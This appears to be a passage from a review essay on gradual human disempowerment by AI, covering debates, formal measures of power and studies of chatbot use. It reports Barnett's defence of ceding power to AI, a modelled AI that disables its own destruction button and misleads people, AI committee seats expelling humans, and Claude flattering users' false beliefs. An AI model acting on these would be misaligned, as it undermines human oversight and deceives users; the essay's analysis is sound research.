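### Whether losing control would be bad

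Handing decisions to AI could improve them. The critic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks it could be a grave mistake *not* to let aligned AI take over. It also matters who held power before. Bales, who mostly sets aside whether disempowerment is bad, says a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control.

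Matthew Barnett, whose comment on Kulveit and colleagues cited the decline of the aristocracy, goes further and defends a peaceful loss of relative power even to AI systems whose goals differ from ours. He argues that people and these systems could both benefit from trade. People without jobs could live off their property, as many retired people do, and the law could protect humans from AI systems as it now protects each person from the far greater strength of everyone else. Barnett adds that AI systems may themselves be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. He compares them to children, whom we want to grow up and pursue their own goals, and thinks the distinction between sentient and non-sentient minds matters more than the one between humans and machines.

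In reply, Ian Turner asked what people would have to trade once machines did nearly everything better. He also doubted that laws would bind superintelligent AI, since chimpanzees could hardly have used a law to keep humans out of their habitat. He suggested that if AI systems earned higher returns on their investments, they would eventually own all the capital.

Barnett and Turner could both be right about wealth. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth and earn 5% a year on it, AI systems own the other 1% and earn 8%, and nobody spends anything. After about 163 years, the AI systems own half of everything, and people are more than 2,800 times as rich as they were at the start. Few would call that a disaster if wealth could buy everything people need. But the supply of land can't grow 2,800-fold, so households would have to bid for it against owners whose share of all wealth kept rising. Households'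 property would protect them only while courts and police enforced their rights to it.

Barnett's moral argument doesn't make disempowerment less likely, and could even be a reason to speed it up. The argument's strength depends on whether AI systems are sentient, which nobody knows. If they are not, people could give up their influence to machines that gain nothing from it. Even if they are, their interests would count alongside people's, not cancel them, so it would still matter whether people had agreed to the change and could live well under it.

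Whether disempowerment would be an "existential catastrophe" is a separate question. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that, on Bales's view, many forms of disempowerment could fall well short of one. A world in which people lived well and had good reason to trust the systems in charge might also fall short, even though they had lost the influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

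### The missing resistance

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out the social processes that would slow or reverse the change. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss makes the next one worse, very little feedback works in the other direction, and people see what is happening but don't organise against it. Jedlička expects workers who lose their jobs to resist, especially since many will be skilled professionals who know how to organise. He also expects China, Europe and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ. A widely believed prediction of disempowerment could even provoke people to prevent it.

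Workers' resistance had mixed results in his historical examples. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent thousands of soldiers, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. The Swing Riots, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines, began in 1830 and had a larger political effect. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) that supporters of parliamentary reform did better in the 1831 election in places close to the riots. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months, but studios still needed writers.

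Drawing on that last example, Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people will resist, but that resistance will become less effective as employers and armies need fewer people. Jedlička's criticism is therefore most convincing about the early stages, when strikes and unrest are still effective. If people won lasting protections then, the later stages might never come.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism. Politicians attend to visible but minor problems and neglect dull but important ones. Each time AI handles a neglected problem without them, officials lose some of their ability to judge such matters, until they no longer have the expertise or standing to challenge its decisions. People keep their votes and formal authority but have little effect on what happens. This is easier to test than a general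 claim about competition, because researchers could check whether officials get worse at spotting errors in areas they have handed over to AI. But it has the fault Jedlička criticizes, since each step makes the next more likely and nothing counteracts the process. A scandal, for example, could make a dull problem visible and force politicians to take it back.

Jedlička doesn't rule out the hypothesis. He thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest or a revolution interrupted them. He also warns that a failed revolt could strengthen whoever is in power and delay change for decades.

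## Mathematical measures of power and agency

Many disagreements about disempowerment would be easier to settle if somebody could measure whether people's influence was falling. Dahl's measure covers only one person's power over another in a single matter. More recent measures count the outcomes a person can bring about, compare what a person can secure with and without an AI adviser, or count the groups that can settle a decision.

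Writing a formula is easier than collecting the numbers it needs, and a measure is useful only if someone could collect them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines a "capability-control gap" as what AI can do minus people's capacity to control it, but acknowledges that neither quantity has an agreed scale.

### Counting the outcomes a person can bring about

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, wanted a general-purpose goal for robots and simulated animals. They suggested in *Empowerment* (2005) that more sugar helps a bacterium in the same way that more money helps a person, by giving it more control over what happens to it. Counting the available actions would not measure this control, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have different results at different times.

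They borrowed a solution from the theory of communication. An agent's actions are like a message, and what the agent perceives afterwards is like the message as it arrives. Mutual information is the number of bits that the later state $S$ reveals, on average, about the action $A$ (which can be a whole series of actions):

$$I(A;S) = \sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{p(s)}$$

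Empowerment is the highest value this can reach if the agent is free to mix its actions in any proportion:

$$\text{Empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Engineers call this maximum a channel capacity. It depends on what the agent could do rather than what it usually does, so empowerment measures power-to.

Suppose a woman who can't drive uses an on-demand minibus that reliably takes her to the market, the library, the clinic or her sister's house. She can choose between four outcomes, so she has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Then an AI system that plans routes for commuters drops two of her destinations, and she has 1 bit. If the minibus also takes her to the wrong one of the remaining two places one time in ten, she has 0.53 bits. If it goes wrong half the time, she has none, because her choice no longer affects where she ends up.

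Empowerment counts options regardless of what they are worth. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an animal that lives in complete darkness and can produce a flash of light and see it. The flash adds to the animal's empowerment whether or not it is useful. By the same reasoning, a prisoner choosing among 16 television channels has more empowerment (4 bits) than a free person choosing between two good jobs (1 bit).

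The result also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. For Klyubin and colleagues, whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right depends on whether the agent perceives a difference. That rule is sensible for robots but works poorly in politics. If a citizen's letter gets a law changed and she never hears about it, the letter adds nothing to her empowerment.

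A more serious problem is that people exercise much of their influence together. One voter almost never changes the result of a national election, so the election adds almost nothing to that voter's empowerment. If people vote independently, their individual influences over a yes-or-no result add up to at most about one bit, even with 50 million voters. A country could therefore lose its elections and the sum of its citizens' empowerment would hardly change. Cowen's test of one person against a united society has the same fault.

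### When help for one person takes power from another

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adapt empowerment to study bystanders, people who share a space with an AI assistant that works for somebody else. An assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager, for example, makes it harder for everyone else to meet. To find out how much power a bystander loses, Yang and colleagues compare a trained assistant with one that acts at random:

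$$D = J_{\text{random}} - J_{\text{trained}}$$

Here $J$ is the bystander's influence over the situation a few moves later, summed over an episode, with later moves counting for less. If $D$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

The experiments took place on a grid of five squares by five, with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked towards a goal square and got a new goal on reaching it. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. They gave the assistants four different sets of abilities and tried 100 random layouts for each. Bystanders lost power in these shares of the layouts:

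| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

One assistant stopped on the bystander's goal. Another left the bystander shut in a corner, because the user never needed to go there. Some assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. None of these assistants had any aim concerning the bystander, so the experiment is a small example of people losing power when nothing is trying to take it from them.

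The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect on bystanders could seem to disempower them in about half the layouts by chance. This makes the rates between 43% and 61% hard to interpret. The 96% rate is much stronger evidence, and so is its contrast with the 27% rate for assistants with exactly the same abilities. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise, whereas the other assistants already allowed for random movements.

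The baseline may also contribute to the 27%. An assistant that acts at random will presumably freeze the bystander by accident now and then. The bystander then does badly in the comparison case, which makes a trained assistant that rarely freezes anyone look good by comparison.

Yang and colleagues also depart from the original definition of empowerment. They measure the information in people's actual behaviour instead of the maximum over all the ways people could behave, so their measure is closer to the influence people exercise than to the influence they have. Strictly speaking, someone who could go anywhere but always walks straight to work has no empowerment by this measure, and a key that its owner never uses adds none.

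The obvious remedy is to have the assistant look after both people. Yang and colleagues tested this on another 110 layouts by adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's in the assistant's objective. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts, a far higher rate than in the main experiment, so the layouts were probably unusual. Under the new objective, the bystander gained power in 52% of the 106, and there was no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each person.

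These simulated bystanders never adapted or complained, whereas a colleague who can't get a meeting room will eventually speak to the manager. The grid results show that bystanders can lose power in this way, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in a real office.

### Protecting the people with the least power

In August 2026 Heitzig and Potham, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), proposed an answer to the question of how much each person counts. They begin by counting goals instead of outcomes. For every goal $g$ that a person might have, $C_g$ is roughly the probability that they would reach it, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

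$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

Someone who can be sure of reaching any of four goals has 2 bits, as before. The two measures differ when people or the world are unreliable. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits, while someone who can be sure of reaching either of two goals has 1 bit. More options can reduce a person's power, because people choose badly from very long menus. An AI system that maximised channel capacity would offer as many options as possible, while one that followed Heitzig and Potham's objective would stop adding them sooner.

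To combine the power of several people, they use

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) determines how strongly the formula protects those with little power. Take the simplest case, $\xi = 1$, with a user and a bystander who have 2 bits each. Then $P$ is 1. If an assistant takes one bit from the bystander and gives it to the user, $P$ falls to 0.68. Giving the user unlimited power would only bring $P$ back to 1, so no gain for the user could more than make up for the bystander's loss.

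Higher values of $\xi$ are much stricter. At $\xi = 10$, no gain for 1,023 other people who started with one bit each could make up for taking away one person's last bit of choice. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this might seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

They also work out how an AI system with this objective would behave in simple situations. If people gave the wrong order 10% of the time, it would ask for confirmation once before doing something irreversible. It would make binding promises, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It would usually let people pause it, but it would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also mislead people about one another's intentions if that helped them reach their goals.

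Heitzig and Potham are not sure that such behaviour is undesirable, because it happens only when it increases people's power by the formula's measure. That reply depends heavily on the formula being complete. The formula adds up what individuals can do, so it has the same difficulty with elections as channel capacity, although a note suggests that one could also score the power of groups. An AI system might calculate that disabling the button made the people affected more powerful on balance, even though they could no longer act together to get rid of the system. So far the proposal rests on proofs and simple examples, and Heitzig and Potham have left empirical tests to a later paper.

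### What a person can secure while taking advice

Oberman, whose model of an AI system that can only talk also dates from August 2026, rejects channel capacity for a different reason. Subtracting one number of bits from another doesn't give the gap between what a person could have attained and what they did attain. His own index is

$$\text{Dis}_t = V^{\text{alone}}_0 - \mathbb{E}[V_t]$$

The first term is what the person could have attained from the start without an adviser. The second is what they can expect at time $t$, given how much of the advice they now follow and what the adviser tends to recommend. Both use the goals the person had at the beginning.

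The index has three parts, which I'll illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose a saver has followed an AI adviser for two years, and the best result they could have achieved alone is 100.

| The saver's prospects, judged by their original goals | Value |
|---|---|
| Alone, from the start | 100 |
| Alone, from where they are now | 85 |
| Still following some advice, if the adviser did its worst | 70 |
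| Still following some advice, as the adviser actually behaves | 80 |

The saver has lost 15 because of the position the advice has already put them in, perhaps with their money in a fund they can't leave. They have lost another 15 in what they can guarantee, because they still follow some advice automatically. The adviser is fairly good, which offsets 10 of the loss. The index is therefore 15 + 15 − 10 = 20, the same as 100 − 80. With a very good adviser, the index can be negative, which means the person has gained.

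The guarantee assumes the worst possible adviser, and Oberman connects this assumption to Pettit's account of domination. But kindness lowers the score on the complete index, so Pettit's slave with a kind master might score close to zero. Reporting the parts of the index separately is therefore better.

They also call for different safeguards. A limit on how much advice a person follows restricts how much of the guarantee is lost, but it doesn't recover money that is already in the wrong fund. The limit also has to be strict. Early mistakes affect every later round, so according to Oberman's bound, a person who follows just 5% of the advice over about ten rounds could lose up to half of what they might have attained.

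Researchers can estimate the share of behaviour that follows the advice. In Oberman's model, switching the adviser's recommendation from one option to another changes the person's chance of choosing the first option by exactly that share, so the share equals Dahl's measure of power. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran an experiment that fits this model well in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. Fifty specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI coding agent, and a coin flip decided which of two defensible methods the agent would favour. Switching the favoured method changed the chance of a given choice by 72 percentage points, so the share was about 0.72 on those decisions.

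The 72% figure doesn't measure how much the specialists lost. Both methods were defensible, so the specialists may have lost little by their own standards when they followed the agent. The agent also gave reasons, which may have convinced some of them.

Oberman's model leaves out lost skills and changes in what people want, both of which matter for disempowerment. Oberman describes a driver who checks an assistant's directions at first, then stops checking, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. The index is still calculated as if the driver could find the way without advice, so it understates the loss. Lukes considered shaping what people want the most effective kind of power. But if a student who wanted to be a lawyer talks to a chatbot for a year and decides to become a nurse, an index based on the student's original goals can't show whether the chatbot manipulated them or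 helped them think.

### Which groups can settle a decision

A measure based on groups can detect collective losses that individual scores miss. The American research organisation RAND published such a measure in April 2026. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. A coalition is decisive if its agreement settles a matter whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

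Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways AI could change these properties. People can lose their places in a decision, AI systems can gain places, or AI systems can control the agenda by shaping which options reach the people who decide.

In a committee of five people that decides by simple majority, any three members can settle a matter, so there are $\binom{5}{3} = 10$ minimal coalitions. If the committee automates some of its work and abolishes two seats, any two of the three remaining members are enough, and there are only 3 minimal coalitions. Humans still make every decision, but fewer of them have a say.

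Now suppose the committee keeps five seats and gives some of them to AI systems. The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, while their membership changes a great deal:

| AI seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When AI systems hold two of the five seats, people still have 60% of the votes, but they can decide something without the AI systems only if all three people agree. When AI systems hold three seats, they can together pass a decision that both people oppose. The human share of seats falls steadily as AI systems are added, but the number of all-human minimal coalitions drops from 10 to 4 with the first AI seat.

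The table treats every member as independent. Two AI seats that run on the same model may well vote alike, in which case they act as one member with two votes. The Banzhaf index measures the effect of this by counting the combinations in which each member's vote changes the result, then giving that count as a share of the total for all members. The American lawyer John Banzhaf used it in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965) to show that three of the six members of the board governing Nassau County, New York, had votes but no power, because any two of the other three already had a majority.

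If all five members of the committee vote independently, each has a fifth of the voting power. If the two AI systems always vote together, their bloc changes the result whenever one or two of the three people support a proposal, which happens in six of the eight possible combinations. Each person changes the result in only two combinations, when the other two people oppose the bloc or when the bloc opposes the other two people:

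| Member | Seats | Combinations in which the vote is decisive | Share of voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bloc | 2 | 6 | 50% |
| First person | 1 | 2 | 16.7% |
| Second person | 1 | 2 | 16.7% |
| Third person | 1 | 2 | 16.7% |

The bloc therefore holds half the voting power with 40% of the seats. It wins if any one person votes with it, so the people can defeat it only by all voting against it. The same arithmetic would apply to a committee with no AI seats if two of its five human members always voted as the same chatbot advised.

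The Banzhaf index treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, which is a well-known weakness. If the three people on this committee nearly always agree, the bloc will rarely get its way against them. The index describes the power that the rules give each member or bloc, but seeing how often that power matters requires voting records.

### Agenda control and the end state

Suppose the committee still consists of five people, but an AI system decides the order in which they consider three plans for a new school. Two members prefer plan A to B and B to C. Two prefer B to C and C to A, and the last prefers C to A and A to B. By majority vote, A beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. If the committee votes on two plans and then votes between the winner and the remaining plan, the plan considered last always wins, as long as everyone votes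 honestly. The AI system can therefore get any of the three plans chosen without having a vote.

Counting by seats would still give 10 all-human minimal coalitions. The problem is worse if the AI system leaves a plan out, because no group of members can choose a plan they have never seen. The AI system then arguably belongs to every decisive coalition for that plan, but only somebody who knew about the missing plan could count it that way. Boudreaux, in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms and "practically invisible".

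Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state, "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". If that coalition consists of one AI system, people have lost all their influence over the decisions in question. But a single minimal coalition isn't always a bad sign, since a five-person committee that requires unanimity for every decision also has only one, the whole committee. The coalition's membership therefore matters much more than the number of coalitions left.

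Two results about human institutions suggest that power can concentrate without anyone seizing it. Gafni (2025) proves that when a group can vote to replace its own voting rule, dictatorship is the only rule that can't be voted out, under certain assumptions about members' preferences and tied votes. *The Politics of Collective Principals* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2022) models several principals who deal jointly with one agent and can change how they make decisions. In every equilibrium, decisive coalitions voluntarily hand over authority until one principal holds it permanently.

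The five-member committee shows how such a process could begin. If everyone is equally likely to vote either way on each question, each member gets the result they want about 69% of the time. In a committee of three, the figure is 75%, so three members can all gain by voting to exclude the other two.

Real committees seldom do this. Many need a larger majority to change their rules, and members who expect to work together for years have reasons not to expel one another. The two results don't mention AI, but they bear on institutions where a bare majority can rewrite the rules. On a five-member committee of this kind, three AI systems that wanted full control could remove the two human members by following the proper procedure.

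The mathematics alone can't establish that the end state would be permanent. Boudreaux gives three reasons to think it would be: the AI systems in control might not give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated. These are claims about how institutions work, and researchers would have to test them separately.

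Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for matters such as military operations and critical infrastructure. The effect of such a requirement depends on its details. When the committee has three AI seats, requiring at least one person to support every decision eliminates the all-AI coalition. But three AI systems that agree would still have to persuade only one of the two people, and they might choose the one who asks fewer questions.

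### The data each measure would need

For most real institutions, nobody has all the numbers that these formulas require:

| Measure | What it needs | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment as channel capacity | The probability of every outcome after every action | Simulations, such as the grid |
| Heitzig and Potham's objective | A list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one | Simple theoretical examples |
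| Advice-channel index | How much advice people follow, their original goals and what they could attain alone | Estimates of how much advice people follow in particular experiments |
| Coalition counts and Banzhaf power | The voting rules, who votes together and who chooses the options | Public rules and, for many parliaments, voting records |

Coalition counts are the closest to practical use. The Council of the European Union, for example, passes most laws if 15 of the 27 member states agree and represent at least 65% of the population, so anyone with a list of populations can work out which coalitions are decisive. But outsiders can't find out which ministers relied on the same AI system, or which proposals an AI system discarded before any minister saw them. A government could start recording both, and they are probably the most useful things to record, because humans are likely to hold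 the formal seats long after AI begins to influence their decisions.

For everyday use, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions AI handles. In June 2026, RAND was still developing "agency audits" based on this research. These indicators are simple to collect but easy to misread. If staff at a benefits office overrode 10% of an AI system's recommendations last year and 2% this year, the system may have improved, or the staff may have stopped checking. The office could find out which by mixing in some recommendations it knew were wrong and counting how many the staff caught.

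Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The benefits office could test this by switching the AI system off for a week and comparing the staff's speed and accuracy with their record from before they used it. If they did badly, this would suggest that they could no longer do the work without the system's recommendations, even if they often overrode them.

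## Measuring disempowerment in AI use and in society

Nobody has most of the numbers the formulas require, so researchers who want results now have to measure what they can observe. Some rate conversations between people and chatbots, some give AI assistants test questions, and others propose statistics for whole economies and governments. Each approach depends on construct validity, which means that an indicator measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a school can count attendance precisely, but attendance is a poor measure of learning because pupils can attend lessons without learning anything.

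### Situational disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of disempowerment in real conversations with an AI assistant. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, the assistant in the study. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on the original paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

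They looked for situational disempowerment, in which a person, within one situation, holds false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not their own, or acts against their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the land is only scrub, when endangered species live there. It might pressure them into ranking jobs above nature, against their deeper values. Or they might know the facts and want to save the forest, but submit a public comment written by the assistant that doesn't express their view.

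This definition leaves out much of what other writers call disempowerment. Prisoners who understand their position and act on their own values are not situationally disempowered, although they can do very little. Losing a skill doesn't count either, unless people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so forgetting how to steer by the stars does not disempower a sailor who has GPS.

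Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen without this kind of loss, but they suggest the two could be connected. Before AI competes with people directly, people who work with AI will compete with people who don't. If the AI users win but their work no longer reflects their values, the economy and culture could drift away from what people want even while people still have jobs.

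Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so every doctor has the potential to disempower patients, even though a good doctor doesn't do so. Similarly, when a user lets Claude decide whether a friend behaved badly, there is potential for Claude's values to replace the user's own, whether or not that happens.

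The sample consisted of 1,499,397 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild, and handing over many decisions in several areas of life counted as severe. When the potential was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message.

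| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Conversations with at least moderate potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | about 7,200 | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | 0.01% to 0.076% | about 7,900 | none found |
| Actions | 0.01% to 0.076% | about 13,200 | 0.018% |

Severe cases are rare, but at these rates a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Rates vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health care and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The overall average therefore depends heavily on how many programmers use the product, and it would rise if they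 left, even if nobody else's conversations changed.

Claude's more common failure was to agree too readily with what users already believed, and it seldom invented falsehoods. In severe cases it told users they were right that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, using words like "CONFIRMED". In other conversations it wrote one romantic message after another, with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying, and users apparently sent the messages unchanged. Some came back regretting it and said things like "it wasn't me". Users had usually asked for these messages and confirmations, and few of them pushed back. The pattern therefore looks more like the voluntary handover that some writers on gradual disempowerment predict than like manipulation of unwilling people.

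### How reliable the figures are

Claude Opus 4.5 found signs of distorted beliefs in about 720 conversations, a tenth of those with at least moderate potential for belief distortion. It found signs of distorted actions in about 270, or 2% of those with at least moderate potential for action distortion. Actions may go wrong just as often but leave less evidence in the conversation. Someone who has adopted a conspiracy theory will probably mention it in the next message, whereas someone who regrets sending an AI-written break-up letter has to return to the same conversation to say so. People who take on somebody else's values may not notice for years. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their rates of actual harm as probable lower bounds.

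That holds only if the model raised few false alarms, and the evidence on this is thin. For signs of actual harm, they checked the model on only a handful of examples. For potential harm, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three kinds of distortion and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to the AI. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But if the four levels were equally common, even a rater who always answered "mild" would come within one level 75% of the time.

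Measuring rare events also requires much larger tests. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If the model wrongly gave the severe rating to one in 200 of the conversations it read, about 550 of those 1,140 would be mistakes. Even a perfect score on 50 conversations would not rule out an error rate several times higher than one in 200. The count probably also leaves out some real cases, because in a separate check the small model discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. The figures give a rough idea of scale, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading them as precise estimates.

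Rating single conversations also misses lasting effects. Suppose a woman asks Claude every evening for a month whether her partner treats her badly. Each conversation might rate as mild, yet together they could end the relationship. Another user might have one severe conversation and forget it the next day after talking to a friend. A transcript also doesn't show what either of them would have done without AI. Finding out requires interviews, records of many sessions with the same user, and randomised trials, all of which Sharma and colleagues recommend. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for personal AI assistants, adds a useful long-term test of whether repeated help leaves people more or less able to act without it.

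Another reason for caution is that Anthropic controls the data and used its own models to rate its own product, and outsiders can't reread the conversations. However, the authors published their rating instructions so that others can apply them to other chatbots, which the authors expect to have quite different rates. They also reported results that are awkward for the company, including that users liked many of the conversations the model flagged.

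### Why users approve, and why the rates rose

Claude.ai users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Among more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average, even when users had apparently come to believe something false. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values. This is unsurprising, since those signs were often expressions of regret.

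*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a similar finding by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more than other people did, and users trusted and preferred these chatbots. Approval is still hard to interpret, because users may have failed to notice that they were being misled, or may have wanted somebody else to decide. They also rated whole conversations, so we can't tell from the ratings whether they would have liked a more careful answer just as much.

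Companies that use such ratings in training may teach their assistants to disempower people. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like and is used to help train assistants. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more answers didn't make the selected ones much more or much less disempowering. So this preference model did little to prevent disempowering answers, but it didn't strongly encourage them either, whereas raw approval ratings might have.

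The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took several months and the cause is unknown. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems, or different users may have started giving ratings.

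Better models alone could raise the rate. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 rated conversations have potential for disempowerment and another 300 are complaints about faulty code. If a new model fixes the code and the complaints disappear, 700 conversations remain and the rate rises from 3% to 4.3%, although no one is worse off. The rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase.

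### Who leads the work

A later study of Claude.ai seems more reassuring. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026, using a five-point scale from AI acting alone to complete human control. The researchers were at Stanford University, though Anthropic ran the analysis for them. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations, while the AI did most or all of the work in 18%. When people were making slide presentations, the AI did most or all of the work in 59% of conversations.

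People were also more careful when more depended on the result. Conversations about high-stakes tasks, such as legal contracts, were nearly twice as long as those about trivial ones, and 13% of users took Claude's answer without changing it, compared with 21% for trivial tasks.

The study covers only the chatbot, however, and leaves out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's products for handing over longer tasks, where AI probably leads much more often. The check on the ratings was also weak. For each rating, the team compared a Claude model's labels with their own on ten conversations. The labels agreed 56% of the time at first. The team then revised the model's instructions until the labels agreed completely, but did not test the revised instructions on new conversations.

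A more fundamental problem with a scale like Shao's is that people can lead a task without determining its result. The specialists in the experiment by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin usually adopted whichever method their AI agent favoured, yet many of them could have counted as leading the work on such a scale.

### Testing how assistants behave

Benchmarks give every assistant the same test questions, so their results don't depend on who is using each product. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour. One AI model wrote 500 requests for each kind, and another scored the answers, starting from ten points and subtracting some for each fault. For example, an assistant loses seven points if it gives the full answer to a student who asked only for guidance.

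| Behaviour | Typical test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request that leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | A user who puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | A paragraph that contains one false claim | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | A user who will do whatever the assistant decides about a major life choice | 39% |
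| Encourage learning | A student who wants guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A user who proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33% |

An overall score would hide large differences between the behaviors tested. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting users' odd values, with 25%. xAI's models did best at correcting false claims and worst at leaving important decisions to users. Newer models sometimes did worse than older ones. Versions of Claude 3.5 scored about 90% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

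People don't agree on what supports agency. When 468 people scored some of the answers, the agreement between each person and the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For example, someone who knows their request is vague may prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore advise against treating the benchmark as a ranking or a target.

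*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten newer models in conversations of up to six exchanges with simulated users. On agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behaviour in 56% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 44%. On learning, they showed the desired behaviour in 46% and avoided the harmful behaviour in 16%. The models often did a student's analysis for them, or opened with a recommendation when a user was choosing between two jobs.

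The 16% comes from conversations in which simulated users had instructions to keep pushing the model towards failure, so it doesn't imply that assistants hold students back in 84% of ordinary conversations. Expert reviewers judged that 71% of the conversations they sampled involved significant or extreme pressure. The experts agreed with the AI judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, in 83% of the cases they reviewed, but Luna was also one of the ten models tested.

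It is also debatable whether recommending a job is a fault. A friend who says "take the first one" when asked for an opinion has not disempowered the person who asked. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 AI benchmarks in which about a fifth never defined what they claimed to measure. ImpactBench does define its behaviours, but finding out whether those behaviours make people less powerful would require studying real users before and after.

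### What development economists have learned

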